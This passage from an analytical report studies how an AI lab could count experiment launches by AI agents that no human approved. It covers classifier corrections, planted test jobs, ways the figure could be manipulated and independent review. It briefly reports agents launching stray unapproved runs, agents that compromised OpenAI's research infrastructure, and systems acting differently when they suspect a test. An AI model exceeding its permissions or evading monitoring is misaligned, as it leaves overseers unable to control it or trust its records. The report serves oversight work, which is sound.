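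Epoch AI has proposed something close to the second, sorting internal logs of AI use into tasks such as "deciding what experiment to run next". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has sorted its coding agents' activity into six phases of research. Mint reports that Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal documents to measure AI-led work.

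For approvals, the classifier should receive the job's configuration, the agent's session log and the messages sent before the launch. It should return one label, approved or unapproved, and the message it relied on, so that a clerk can check the label in seconds. The laboratory should remove or clearly mark the agent's own claims of approval in these inputs, since they could mislead a classifier too. A classifier built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots, a risk Pistillo and colleagues raise about AI monitors.

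### Correcting for the classifier's errors

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss an unapproved launch, or it can flag an approved one. Sensitivity is the share of truly unapproved launches that it labels unapproved. Specificity is the share of truly approved launches that it labels approved. The share that it reports mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

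Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier labels 10 per cent of launches as unapproved, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. Correcting for these errors gives a true share of (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

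In a set of 2,000 launches, for example, about 118 are unapproved, and the classifier flags 106 of them. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 1,882 approved launches, or 94. Nearly half of the 200 flagged launches are therefore false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many false flags when most launches are approved.

When the true share is low, the result depends mainly on specificity. If sensitivity were 80 per cent instead of 90, the corrected share would rise only from 5.9 to 6.7 per cent. If specificity were 97 per cent instead of 95, it would rise to 8.0 per cent, and at 90 per cent specificity it would fall to zero, since false alarms alone would account for every flag. Below 90 per cent specificity, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible and means that the specificity figure does not fit that month's launches. The formula also fails if sensitivity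 and specificity add up to 100 per cent, because the classifier then flags approved and unapproved launches equally often.

The laboratory has to measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on launches whose status it already knows. For example, clerks might take 40 unapproved and 360 approved launches that they sorted by hand in earlier months and find that the classifier labels 36 and 342 of them correctly. Sensitivity would then be 90 per cent and specificity 95 per cent, but with only 360 approved launches in the test, specificity could be anywhere from roughly 92 to 97 per cent. Even if the sensitivity figure were exact, the corrected share of unapproved launches could lie anywhere between about 2.4 and 8.0 per cent. A test on old, well-documented launches also probably makes both rates look too good, because those launches are easier to classify than the untidy ones for which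 the laboratory needs the classifier. The test set should therefore come from the same kind of records as the count.

### Checking by hand

With only 200 flags, clerks can do better than the formula by reading them all. They discard the 94 false alarms and keep the 106 real cases. The 1,800 launches that the classifier passed remain unchecked, and some of them may be unapproved.

The clerks draw 300 of these launches at random and check each one against the full records. If they find no errors, the laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because a true rate of 1 per cent would produce an error-free sample only about 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). When a sample has no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so 100 checks put it at about 3 per cent and 1,000 put it at about 0.3 per cent. One error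 in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

An error rate below 1 per cent means fewer than 18 unapproved launches among the 1,800. Adding these to the 106 confirmed cases gives an unapproved share of between 5.3 and 6.2 per cent. This range is much narrower than the one from the formula, but it required 500 hand checks.

The sample of launches that clerks check must be random. If they check the most recent launches, or those with the clearest records, a clean result is weak evidence about the others. Even a random sample can miss a fault that affects one small team, so a laboratory with forty teams may want some checks in each. Clerks also make mistakes, so a second clerk should repeat part of the work without seeing the first one's answers.

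Clerks drawing a random sample will also miss launches that don't appear in the records. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a test that could cover this gap. To measure how well companies review their agents' work, they would plant known flaws across all agent activity and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They cite two US precedents. Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of working screeners, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows.

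A laboratory could adapt this by having a small team start harmless jobs from agent accounts without approval, some of them on rented GPUs, and check how many the count finds. If the clerks find 45 of 50, the whole process has a sensitivity of about 90 per cent, with jobs missed because of missing records taken into account. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people and AI systems may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the team should tell nobody else which jobs are planted. It should remove the planted jobs before anyone calculates the share.

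## Calculating the share: one week counted sixteen ways

In this invented example, a laboratory's agents launched 2,000 runs in 200 launch groups and used 10,000 GPU-hours in one week. The records are complete, and clerks have matched each launch group to the approval that covers it, if there is one.

| Launches | Approval | Runs | Launch groups | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Specific, one for each run | 10 | 10 | 5,000 |
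| Training sweep | Batch, one for the whole sweep | 200 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Evaluations | Blanket, one standing rule | 1,700 | 170 | 850 |
| Exploratory training runs | One compute budget | 80 | 16 | 2,000 |
| Stray training runs | None | 10 | 3 | 150 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 200 | 10,000 |

Each large training run used 500 GPU-hours, and a researcher read and accepted a description of each one. The sweep tried 200 combinations of settings at 10 GPU-hours each, and the researcher approved the whole plan once. The evaluations ran under a standing rule that lets agents test the team's own models without asking, provided that no launch group uses more than 50 GPU-hours. They ran in groups of ten, at half a GPU-hour per evaluation. The exploratory runs drew on a budget for experiments on one named model. The stray runs trained a different model, so neither the budget nor the rule covered them.

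Real clusters show the same mix of many tiny jobs and a few that use most of the GPU time, and the split is often more extreme. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of job records from Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023. On one of the lab's two clusters, evaluations made up 92.9 per cent of jobs and used 0.8 per cent of the GPU time, while the long first stage of training made up 3.2 per cent of jobs and used 94 per cent. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan used by a single language-model project. Jobs that fitted on one eight-GPU machine made up 76.9 per cent of jobs and used 1.8 per cent of the GPU time, while those on 17 or more machines made up 3.3 per cent and used 73.3 per cent. These figures cover all jobs, whoever launched them, and agents may launch a different mix.

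### The sixteen results

Each row of the next table uses a different counting unit, and each column accepts one more form of approval than the column to its left. The percentages are the shares that count as unapproved. The columns add budgets before blanket rules because a budget at least limits the total that agents can spend.

| Counted by | Specific only | Also batch | Also budget | Also blanket |
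|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 99.5 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 0.5 |
| Launch groups | 95 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| Training runs only | 96.7 | 30 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GPU-hours | 50 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 |

In the row for runs, the 10 large training runs and the 200 runs of the sweep have a specific or batch approval. The other 1,790 of the 2,000 runs have neither, which gives 89.5 per cent. In the row for launch groups, budgets also count as approval, so 10 + 1 + 16 = 27 groups are approved. The other 173 of the 200 groups are not, which gives 86.5 per cent.

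The row for training runs excludes the 1,700 evaluations from both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves a denominator of 300. Specific and batch approvals cover 210 of these runs, so 90, or 30 per cent, ran without either. The ten large runs used 5,000 of the 10,000 GPU-hours, so if only specific approvals count, half of the computing went to experiments without one.

When experiments are counted in launch groups, the sweep is a single experiment, so its approval could count as specific. That would lower the first figure in that row from 95 to 94.5 per cent. The table gives each approval the same label in every row so that the same decisions count as sign-off in every row of a column.

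If the laboratory used launch groups as its main unit and counted covered launches as unapproved, its main figure would be 94.5 per cent, reported alongside a figure of 89.5 per cent for runs. Another company with an identical week could publish 0.5 per cent without miscalculating or hiding any launches.

### Which choice moves the result most

Every cell follows from one subtraction:

unapproved share = 100 per cent − the portions of all launches that fall under an accepted form of approval

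The portions differ by unit.

| Percentage of | Specific | Batch | Budget | Blanket | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 85 | 0.5 |
| Launch groups | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Training runs | 3.3 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| GPU-hours | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

Accepting a form of approval lowers the share by exactly the portion approved that way. Accepting the standing rule has the largest effect, lowering the shares of runs and launch groups by 85 points each, because the evaluations make up 85 per cent of both. It lowers the share of GPU-hours by only 8.5 points, because the evaluations use little compute, and has no effect on the share of training runs, which doesn't include them. A laboratory that accepted the standing rule but not the budget would report 4.5 per cent of runs, but the sixteen cells leave out this combination.

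For runs and launch groups, the share depends almost entirely on one signature on one rule. For training runs, it depends on the sweep, where a single approval changes the share by 66.7 points. No signature matters as much in GPU-hours, where the ten specific approvals change the share by 5 points each, and the sweep and budget approvals by 20 each.

The choice of unit can matter almost as much as the choice of approvals. If budgets count but blanket rules don't, the share is 86.5 per cent of launch groups and 3.3 per cent of training runs, a difference of 83 points. If all four forms of approval count, the choice of unit changes the result by less than three points, because only the stray runs remain. A reader can therefore largely ignore the unit if a company accepts every form, but needs to know it if the company accepts only specific and batch approvals.

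The Shanghai figures show how large the effect could be in a real laboratory. Suppose agents had launched every job on that cluster, a standing rule had covered the evaluations, and people had specifically approved everything else. If the rule didn't count as approval, the unapproved share would be 92.9 per cent of jobs but 0.8 per cent of GPU time.

Only the stray runs count as lacking approval in all sixteen cells. They make up 0.5 per cent of the runs, 1.5 per cent of both the launch groups and the GPU-hours, and 3.3 per cent of the training runs. For anyone looking for agents that exceed their permissions, the number of stray runs, ten in three groups, is more informative than any of these percentages.

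The 30 per cent for GPU-hours represents 3,000 GPU-hours used on experiments the agents chose themselves. This figure is similar to the allowance that Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report, but it measures what agents used rather than what they were allowed to use. People had permitted 2,850 of the 3,000 GPU-hours in advance.

A share for the whole laboratory can also hide a project that nobody is following. Pistillo and colleagues make this point about company-wide automation figures, since people may have some part in most work while agents lead every task in one line of research. They propose flagging any such line. Suppose the exploratory and stray runs all belong to one project, with 90 runs, 19 launch groups and 2,150 GPU-hours. If specific and batch approvals count, the project's unapproved share is 100 per cent in every unit, although the laboratory's unapproved share of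 GPU-hours is 30 per cent.

### Changes that need no change in attention

The share of runs launched without human sign-off can change a lot even when people read exactly as much as before. The following three changes all start from 89.5 per cent, the share when both specific and batch approvals count as sign-off.

First, the sweep grows from 200 runs to 2,000. The agent makes each run a tenth as long, so the sweep still uses 2,000 GPU-hours, and the researcher still approves the plan once. The total is now 3,800 runs. The same 1,790 lack an accepted approval, so the share falls to 47.1 per cent.

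In the second case, the researcher reads the plan for the original sweep but, instead of approving it, adds 2,000 GPU-hours to the agent's budget. The sweep then runs on that budget. The record shows an amount but no description, so 1,990 of the 2,000 runs, or 99.5 per cent, lack an accepted approval.

In the last change, the laboratory divides by all runs that week, including 500 that people launched, instead of only those that agents launched. The numerator stays at 1,790, the denominator becomes 2,500, and the share drops to 71.6 per cent.

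The next table shows the same three changes in the other units, assuming that 100 of the 500 human-launched runs were training runs and that the 500 runs formed 50 launch groups and used 5,000 GPU-hours.

| Week | Runs | Launch groups | Training runs only | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 89.5 | 94.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Sweep of 2,000 shorter runs | 47.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Sweep moved under the budget | 99.5 | 95 | 96.7 | 50 |
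| Human-launched runs added | 71.6 | 75.6 | 22.5 | 20 |

The unapproved share of launch groups changes least when the sweep changes, because the sweep is one of 200 groups however many runs it contains. For the same reason, that share barely depends on whether anyone read the plan for the sweep's 2,000 GPU-hours of work. Splitting the sweep into more, shorter runs doesn't change the share of GPU-hours. If the extra runs kept their original length, the sweep would use 20,000 GPU-hours, and the unapproved share of GPU-hours would fall from 30 to 10.7 per cent. Adding the human-launched runs lowers the share in every unit.

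Sweeps can be large enough for this to matter. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) reports interviews with 11 of the most frequent users of a cluster at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation. Seven said that more than half of their jobs were repetitive training runs on a single GPU, for purposes including the search for good settings, and four of those seven put the share above 95 per cent. They were working in 2020, before agents could launch such jobs for them.

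The size of sweeps also affects a figure that OpenAI already publishes, the number of experiments per active experimenter. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this figure had reached its highest level in August since its records began in January 2025. It noted that the rise accompanied wider use of Codex and that available computing power had also grown. OpenAI explains in its notes on method who counts as a researcher, but not what counts as an experiment. In the invented week, the larger sweep would raise such a figure by 90 per cent if each run counted as an experiment, but would not change it if each launch group did.

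Stopping a run early can raise the share too. On the Japanese cluster, jobs that users cancelled used 73.5 per cent of the GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a generous time limit, watch the results and stop the run once it has converged or is no longer worth continuing. If the researcher in the invented week had stopped each of the ten large runs halfway, the agents would have used 7,500 GPU-hours. The 3,000 without a specific or batch approval would be 40 per cent of that instead of 30, so closer supervision would have made the laboratory's figure worse.

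The kind of work also changes over a project's life. Konishi and colleagues saw jobs on 17 to 32 machines run steadily from mid-January to early March 2025, while the team trained its main models. Jobs on 3 to 16 machines became more frequent from mid-February, probably as the team adapted those models to particular tasks. If people approve large jobs one by one and let smaller ones run within a budget, the unapproved share of GPU-hours will rise as such a project matures, even if the approval rules stay the same.

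A safety measure can have the same effect within days. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra, its most capable model at the time, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. OpenAI does not report how people approved either kind of work. But if the invented laboratory responded to a similar restriction by moving half of the computing for its large runs to experiments under the budget, its unapproved share of GPU-hours would rise from 30 to 55 per cent, even though its research was more tightly controlled.

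Published measures of agents' success can have the same problem. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the recent improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If an agent's tasks were split equally between the two, it would succeed 52 per cent of the time. If nine tasks in ten were monitoring, it would succeed 73.6 per cent of the time without having become better at either.

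A laboratory can tell a change in the mix of work from a change in practice by recalculating this week's share with last week's mix. It multiplies this week's unapproved share for each kind of work by that kind's proportion of last week's work, then adds the results. If the total equals last week's share, the change in the share came from the mix. This works only if the kinds of work are defined the same way each week, so the laboratory should define them by recorded facts, such as training or evaluation and a range of GPU-hours.

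### Numbers to give beside the share

The share becomes less informative as agents launch more runs. If they launched ten times as many evaluations in the invented week under the same standing rule, 98.8 per cent of runs would lack a specific or batch approval. If the standing rule counted as sign-off, the share would fall to 0.06 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to inflate any proportion between human and AI work from now on. They cite an OpenAI project in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on a famous mathematical problem.

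A clerk can compile three simple, more robust figures from the same records: the number of human approvals behind the week's launches, the average number of experiments per approval, and the largest number of experiments under any one approval.

Launches in the invented week relied on 13 human approvals. Ten were specific, and the other three were the batch approval, the budget and the standing rule, which counts even though it may be months old. Together the 13 approvals cover 1,990 runs, an average of 153 each. The standing rule covers the most, at 1,700. Counted in launch groups, the average is 15 per approval and the most under one approval is 170.

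Ten of the 13 approvals covered one run each, so the median is 1. The average is 153, mostly because of the standing rule, and could suggest that a typical approval covered a large sweep. The largest number of runs under one approval is worth publishing because it makes this skew obvious.

Following the same 13 approvals through the three changes shows why a laboratory should report these counts twice, once for all approvals and once for those it accepts as sign-off. In this example the laboratory accepts specific and batch approvals, which the next table covers.

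| Week | Unapproved share of runs | Accepted approvals | Runs per approval | Most runs under one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 89.5 | 11 | 19 | 200 |
| Sweep of 2,000 shorter runs | 47.1 | 11 | 183 | 2,000 |
| Sweep moved under the budget | 99.5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-launched runs added | 71.6 | 11 | 19 | 200 |

The share almost halves when the sweep grows, but this isn't evidence of better oversight, because there are still 11 approvals and one of them now covers ten times as many runs. Adding human-launched runs to the denominator leaves the three counts unchanged. Moving the sweep under the budget is harder to spot from this table, because the remaining ten approvals cover one run each and look exemplary. The counts for all approvals provide the missing information. If the addition to the budget counts as an approval, 13 approvals still cover 1,990 runs, so the laboratory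 has only relabeled one approval.

The number of approvals also roughly indicates how much time people spent reading run descriptions that week. At three minutes per description, 13 approvals take 39 minutes, whereas approving each of the 2,000 runs would take 100 hours. We should therefore expect a high share of unapproved runs at any laboratory that uses agents heavily.

One human decision can set off hundreds of experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent. VentureBeat explains that the system, called autoresearch, repeatedly forms a hypothesis, edits the training code, runs it for a fixed time (typically five minutes on one GPU) and keeps the change if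 the result improves. In another session it completed 126 experiments overnight.

Suppose an agent in the invented week had also run 700 such experiments, at five minutes each, after a researcher told it only to start. Each experiment is its own launch group because the agent chose it after reading earlier results. Together they use about 58 GPU-hours. If specific and batch approvals both count, the unapproved share would rise from 89.5 to 92.2 per cent of runs and from 94.5 to 98.8 per cent of launch groups. The unapproved share of GPU-hours would rise only from 30 to 30.4 per cent, although experiments this small led to Karpathy's 20 improvements.

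The example also shows a gap in the size limit for debugging runs. If the laboratory leaves out every launch group below one GPU-hour, it leaves out all 700 experiments, and none of the shares changes. The experiments would appear only in the separate tally of groups below the limit. The laboratory can close the gap by applying the limit to the total an agent launches in one session, which here is 58 GPU-hours. Either way, the count of experiments that one decision set off should include the small ones.

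These counts can also improve without better review. If the managers of ten teams each signed the standing rule for their own agents, and the evaluations were divided equally among the teams, the laboratory would have 22 approvals instead of 13. Runs per approval would fall from 153 to about 90, and the largest number under one approval would fall from 1,700 to the sweep's 200, but nobody would have read any more evaluation plans. Asking the researcher to click once for each of the sweep's 200 runs would also improve the numbers, but the researcher would probably check each run less carefully, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests.

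Also reporting the GPU-hours under the largest approval makes the first of these manoeuvres less useful. In the invented week, that figure is 2,000 for both the sweep and the budget, and it stays at 2,000 however many managers sign the rule for evaluations.

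## Publishing a figure that outsiders can compare and check

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on what agents do in their research. None of these figures is enough to calculate the share of launches that no human approved, though some resemble a count of launches.

### What the companies publish now

The closest figure to a count of launches is the number of experiments per active experimenter that OpenAI reports. OpenAI doesn't define "experiment", and because the figure is an average per person, it doesn't show whether people or agents launched the experiments. The average is 30 whether ten researchers start 300 experiments by hand or their agents start all 300 unasked.

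According to OpenAI's notes on its September data, the data on coding agents cover most but not all of their use because the tools change quickly. The charts of success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These rules suit a success rate but would be risky in a count of unapproved launches. A new tool with a dozen users may not have an approval step yet, and a 50-user minimum would remove it from the data.

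According to the same report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Interventions happen while the agent is working, so they can occur with or without approvals. If an agent launches twenty runs unasked and the researcher later corrects a mistake in its analysis, the task has an intervention but no approval. If the researcher instead writes a full sweep plan into the opening request and the agent finishes alone, the task has an approval and probably no intervention. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, on which an agent may have used a lot of computing.

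On 18 November OpenAI extended its success-rate data to October. It estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates by type of work for August to October: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The rate was 35 per cent for launching training runs and 79 per cent for monitoring them. People did not necessarily sign off the other 65 per cent of launching tasks. Some presumably failed because of a bad configuration file, and a broken run may start without approval just as a working one may.

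OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae reports that, for GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. Knowing where an idea came from helps show who directs the research, but it doesn't show whether anyone approved the experiments that tested the idea.

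Anthropic's index of how much research Claude does relies on a list of tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI modelled the list on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. O\*NET's own tasks are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task for computer and information research scientists is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI instead split the work of a frontier AI company into six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and then into more than sixty tasks. It describes its ratings of these tasks, on the scale from 0 to 5, as quite subjective.

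| Rating | AI's part in the task | Did a person approve the launches? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Agents launched nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help that doesn't change how the work is done | A person probably launched them |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | Probably, but the review may come afterwards |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction | Unknown |
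| 4 | Does most of the task while a person supervises and approves the output | Unknown, because the approval concerns the output |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Probably not individually, though a budget may cover them |

Anthropic applied this scale to its own records, and Claude did much of the rating. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. In August, 26 per cent of the work was at level 4 and none was at level 5. Agents could still have launched experiments without approval, because a task stays at level 4 as long as a person supervises it and approves the output, even if an agent launches a hundred unapproved experiments within it. To calculate the share of launches that were unapproved, an outsider would also need to know how many launches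 each task included and which ones a person approved.

Comparing two companies is difficult even when they publish the same kind of figure. Naam compared charts of success rates from Google and OpenAI, and found that agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI number to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, and Google's chart covers only one period. The share of experiments launched without human approval would be even harder to compare, because companies can also differ in what they count as a launch and as an approval.

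### A table that readers can recalculate

A laboratory can avoid much of this trouble by publishing counts for each type of approval, so that readers can calculate whichever percentage they want. Suppose a laboratory's agents launched 4,000 runs in 500 launch groups in November, and the laboratory published the following table.

| Approval | Runs | Launch groups | Percentage of GPU-hours | Human approvals |
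|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 40 | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| Batch | 800 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Compute budget | 360 | 90 | 18 | 6 |
| Blanket | 2,700 | 340 | 12 | 3 |
| None | 60 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| No readable record | 40 | 8 | 2 | Unknown |
| Total | 4,000 | 500 | 100 | 53 |

If launches under budgets and standing rules count as unapproved, 442 of the 500 launch groups (88.4 per cent) had no approval. If nobody approved the 8 groups without a readable record either, the share is 90 per cent. The laboratory would therefore publish unapproved shares of 88.4 to 90 per cent of launch groups, 78 to 79 per cent of runs, and 32 to 34 per cent of GPU-hours. A reader who accepts standing rules and budgets as sign-off can add those rows to the approved ones, which lowers the unapproved share to 2.4 to 4 per cent of launch groups. The last column shows that nine human decisions (six budgets and three rules)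 covered 430 of the groups.

The table needs some notes beside it:

- the definitions of a run, a launch group, an agent launch and each form of approval, with a version number
- the clusters, rented machines and agent platforms that the count covers, and an estimate of the computing outside them
- the launches left out, such as those below the size limit for debugging, with their number and their share of GPU-hours
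- the number of launches in which a person submitted a configuration that an agent had written
- the largest number of runs, and the largest share of GPU-hours, under any one approval
- the date of every change to the definitions, the approval rules, the software's default settings or the way the laboratory keeps records

The notes should also explain whether the way doubtful cases are counted raises or lowers the figure. Anthropic did this when it reported that about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research went to safety work in one week of July. Soni reports that the company counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Readers can therefore tell that the true figure is more likely to be above 6 per cent than below it.

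Laboratories should report training runs and evaluations in separate tables. If a laboratory has different rules for its most capable models, it should also separate the tables by class of model. Two companies can then compare, for example, how many of their agents' training runs had specific approval, even if one runs ten times as many evaluations.

### Marking breaks in the series

When a definition or method changes partway through a run of published figures, statisticians call it a break in the series. OpenAI's success rates contain one, as Naam notes that the November report used an updated methodology. The September report covers January to July and the November report gives rates for March to October, so they overlap from March to July. Where both reports use the same task lengths, comparing their rates for the same month shows how much the new method changed the result. A laboratory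 that changes its counting method should count at least one period under both the old and new rules and publish both results.

Suppose the laboratory in the example starts to include rented GPUs in December. It checks its November records and finds another 100 launch groups on rented machines, of which 60 had neither a specific nor a batch approval. Under the new rule, the share is 502 out of 600, or 83.7 per cent, for November and 85 per cent for December. A reader who saw only the 88.4 per cent published for November and the 85 per cent for December would think the share had fallen, when under the same rule it had risen.

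The work being counted can also change abruptly while the counting rules stay the same. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with more restrictions. For the next two and a half weeks, most of the GPUs used for reinforcement-learning experiments with Astra-class models ran tests of safety and security improvements. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into higher-security research environments, and much of the computing then moved to other models.

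The figures already given for the following week (down 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models, up 17.2 per cent for the others, about 85 per cent of the loss offset) are enough to work out how the mix changed. If Astra-class models had A GPUs before the change and other models had B, then:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B is therefore about 2.9 times A. The Astra-class models' share of the GPUs fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent, so anyone who saw only the total would have missed almost all of the change.

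A table of launches from that summer would need dated marks at 20 July and 7 August, and separate rows for Astra-class models. It would also need a note on the weeks between those dates, because people may have looked more closely at tests of new security controls than at ordinary experiments. If so, the share for those weeks would be a poor guide to normal practice. Dated marks will probably become more common. Anthropic expects its own measurements to shift if companies coordinate on slowing frontier development.

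### Moving the figure without changing the work

A company under pressure to report a low share has easier ways to get one than reading more plans. The next table applies six of them to the November example and gives the check that would expose each one. The percentages are for launches with no specific or batch approval, except in the row on the standing rule.

| Change | Effect on the share | Check |
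|---|---|---|
| Splitting each of the 40 specifically approved runs into 100 jobs and counting jobs as runs | 78 to 39.2 per cent of runs | Find jobs that continue from another job's saved model with the same settings, and count them as one run |
| Giving every ten groups of evaluations one shared label | 88.4 to 70.1 per cent of launch groups | Look in the agents' session logs for launch decisions made after the first run in a group started |
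| Adding 4,000 tiny evaluations to one approved plan | 78 to 39 per cent of runs | Separate training from evaluation, and compare with the share of GPU-hours |
| Widening a standing rule to take in the 12 groups without any approval | 2.4 to 0 per cent of groups with no approval of any kind | Apply October's version of the rule to November's launches |
| Having researchers submit the agents' files for 200 of the groups under standing rules | 88.4 to 80.7 per cent of launch groups | Add back the agent-written configurations that people submitted |
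| Moving the 90 groups under budgets to rented GPUs outside the count | 88.4 to 85.9 per cent of launch groups | Compare the records with the cloud bills |

Most of these changes can also have an innocent cause. Teams split long runs into shorter jobs because clusters limit how long a job may last, and they merge small jobs to reduce the load on the scheduler. Finding one of these changes shows only that the figure moved for a reason other than closer reading, and the laboratory can then explain the change in a note.

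Splitting jobs, sharing labels and adding tiny evaluations barely change the share of GPU-hours used by unapproved experiments, which stays at about 32 per cent. To halve that share, the laboratory would have to double its total computing and use all the extra capacity for approved experiments, which few companies would do just to improve a statistic. GPU-hours are therefore the hardest unit to manipulate cheaply. They still cannot replace the other units, because an agent's small experiments add very little to the total.

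Code presents a similar problem. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that engineers would probably become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of a company's code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. An agent can generate small evaluations just as easily, so any share that counts a small evaluation the same as a large training run is easy to inflate.

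A company can also choose which period to publish. Anthropic's figure for safety computing came from a single sample week, 13 to 20 July, according to Mint. Nothing suggests that the company chose the week because of its result, but readers can't rule that out. Announcing the reporting periods a year ahead would remove the doubt.

### Who could check the count

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done the work closest to this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found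 most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, since Anthropic itself says that AI will soon double its pace of progress.

Reviewers with this kind of access can disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. In May, METR (2026) had judged an earlier report more harshly, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a problematic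 framing.

A count of launches would be easier to check than most of that evidence. METR found that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, whereas a launch group either has a matching approval or does not, once the definitions are fixed. The reviewer would need four things from the laboratory:

1. At the end of each week, before anyone calculates a share, the laboratory sends the reviewer a fingerprint of that week's launch and approval records. This exposes any later edits.
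2. The reviewer draws a random sample of launch groups from the scheduler's own records and traces each one to its approval.
3. The reviewer runs the laboratory's counting program on the full records and compares the result with the published table.
4. The laboratory lets the reviewer publish the number of disagreements, even if the records themselves stay secret.

The first step does not catch a record that was false from the start or a launch that never reached the scheduler. To catch those, the reviewer needs the cloud bills and the planted jobs that the laboratory uses to test its own count.

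Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published measurements. They could check a count while it accumulates and ask a researcher about a strange approval the same day, but they would be there at the company's invitation. METR is similarly dependent. According to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its reviews, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be more independent if it had a legal right to the records.

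Readers also need to know what a reviewer did not check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Similarly, a reviewer who is said to have "verified" the share of experiments launched without sign-off may have repeated the arithmetic without examining any approval records.

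### What companies would call confidential

A company would probably object first to publishing its total GPU-hours, which reveal the scale of its research. It would also want to keep secret the names and sizes of unreleased models, the settings in its sweep plans and the text that approvers saw, since competitors could use these to learn what it is trying. Approvers also have an interest in keeping their names unpublished.

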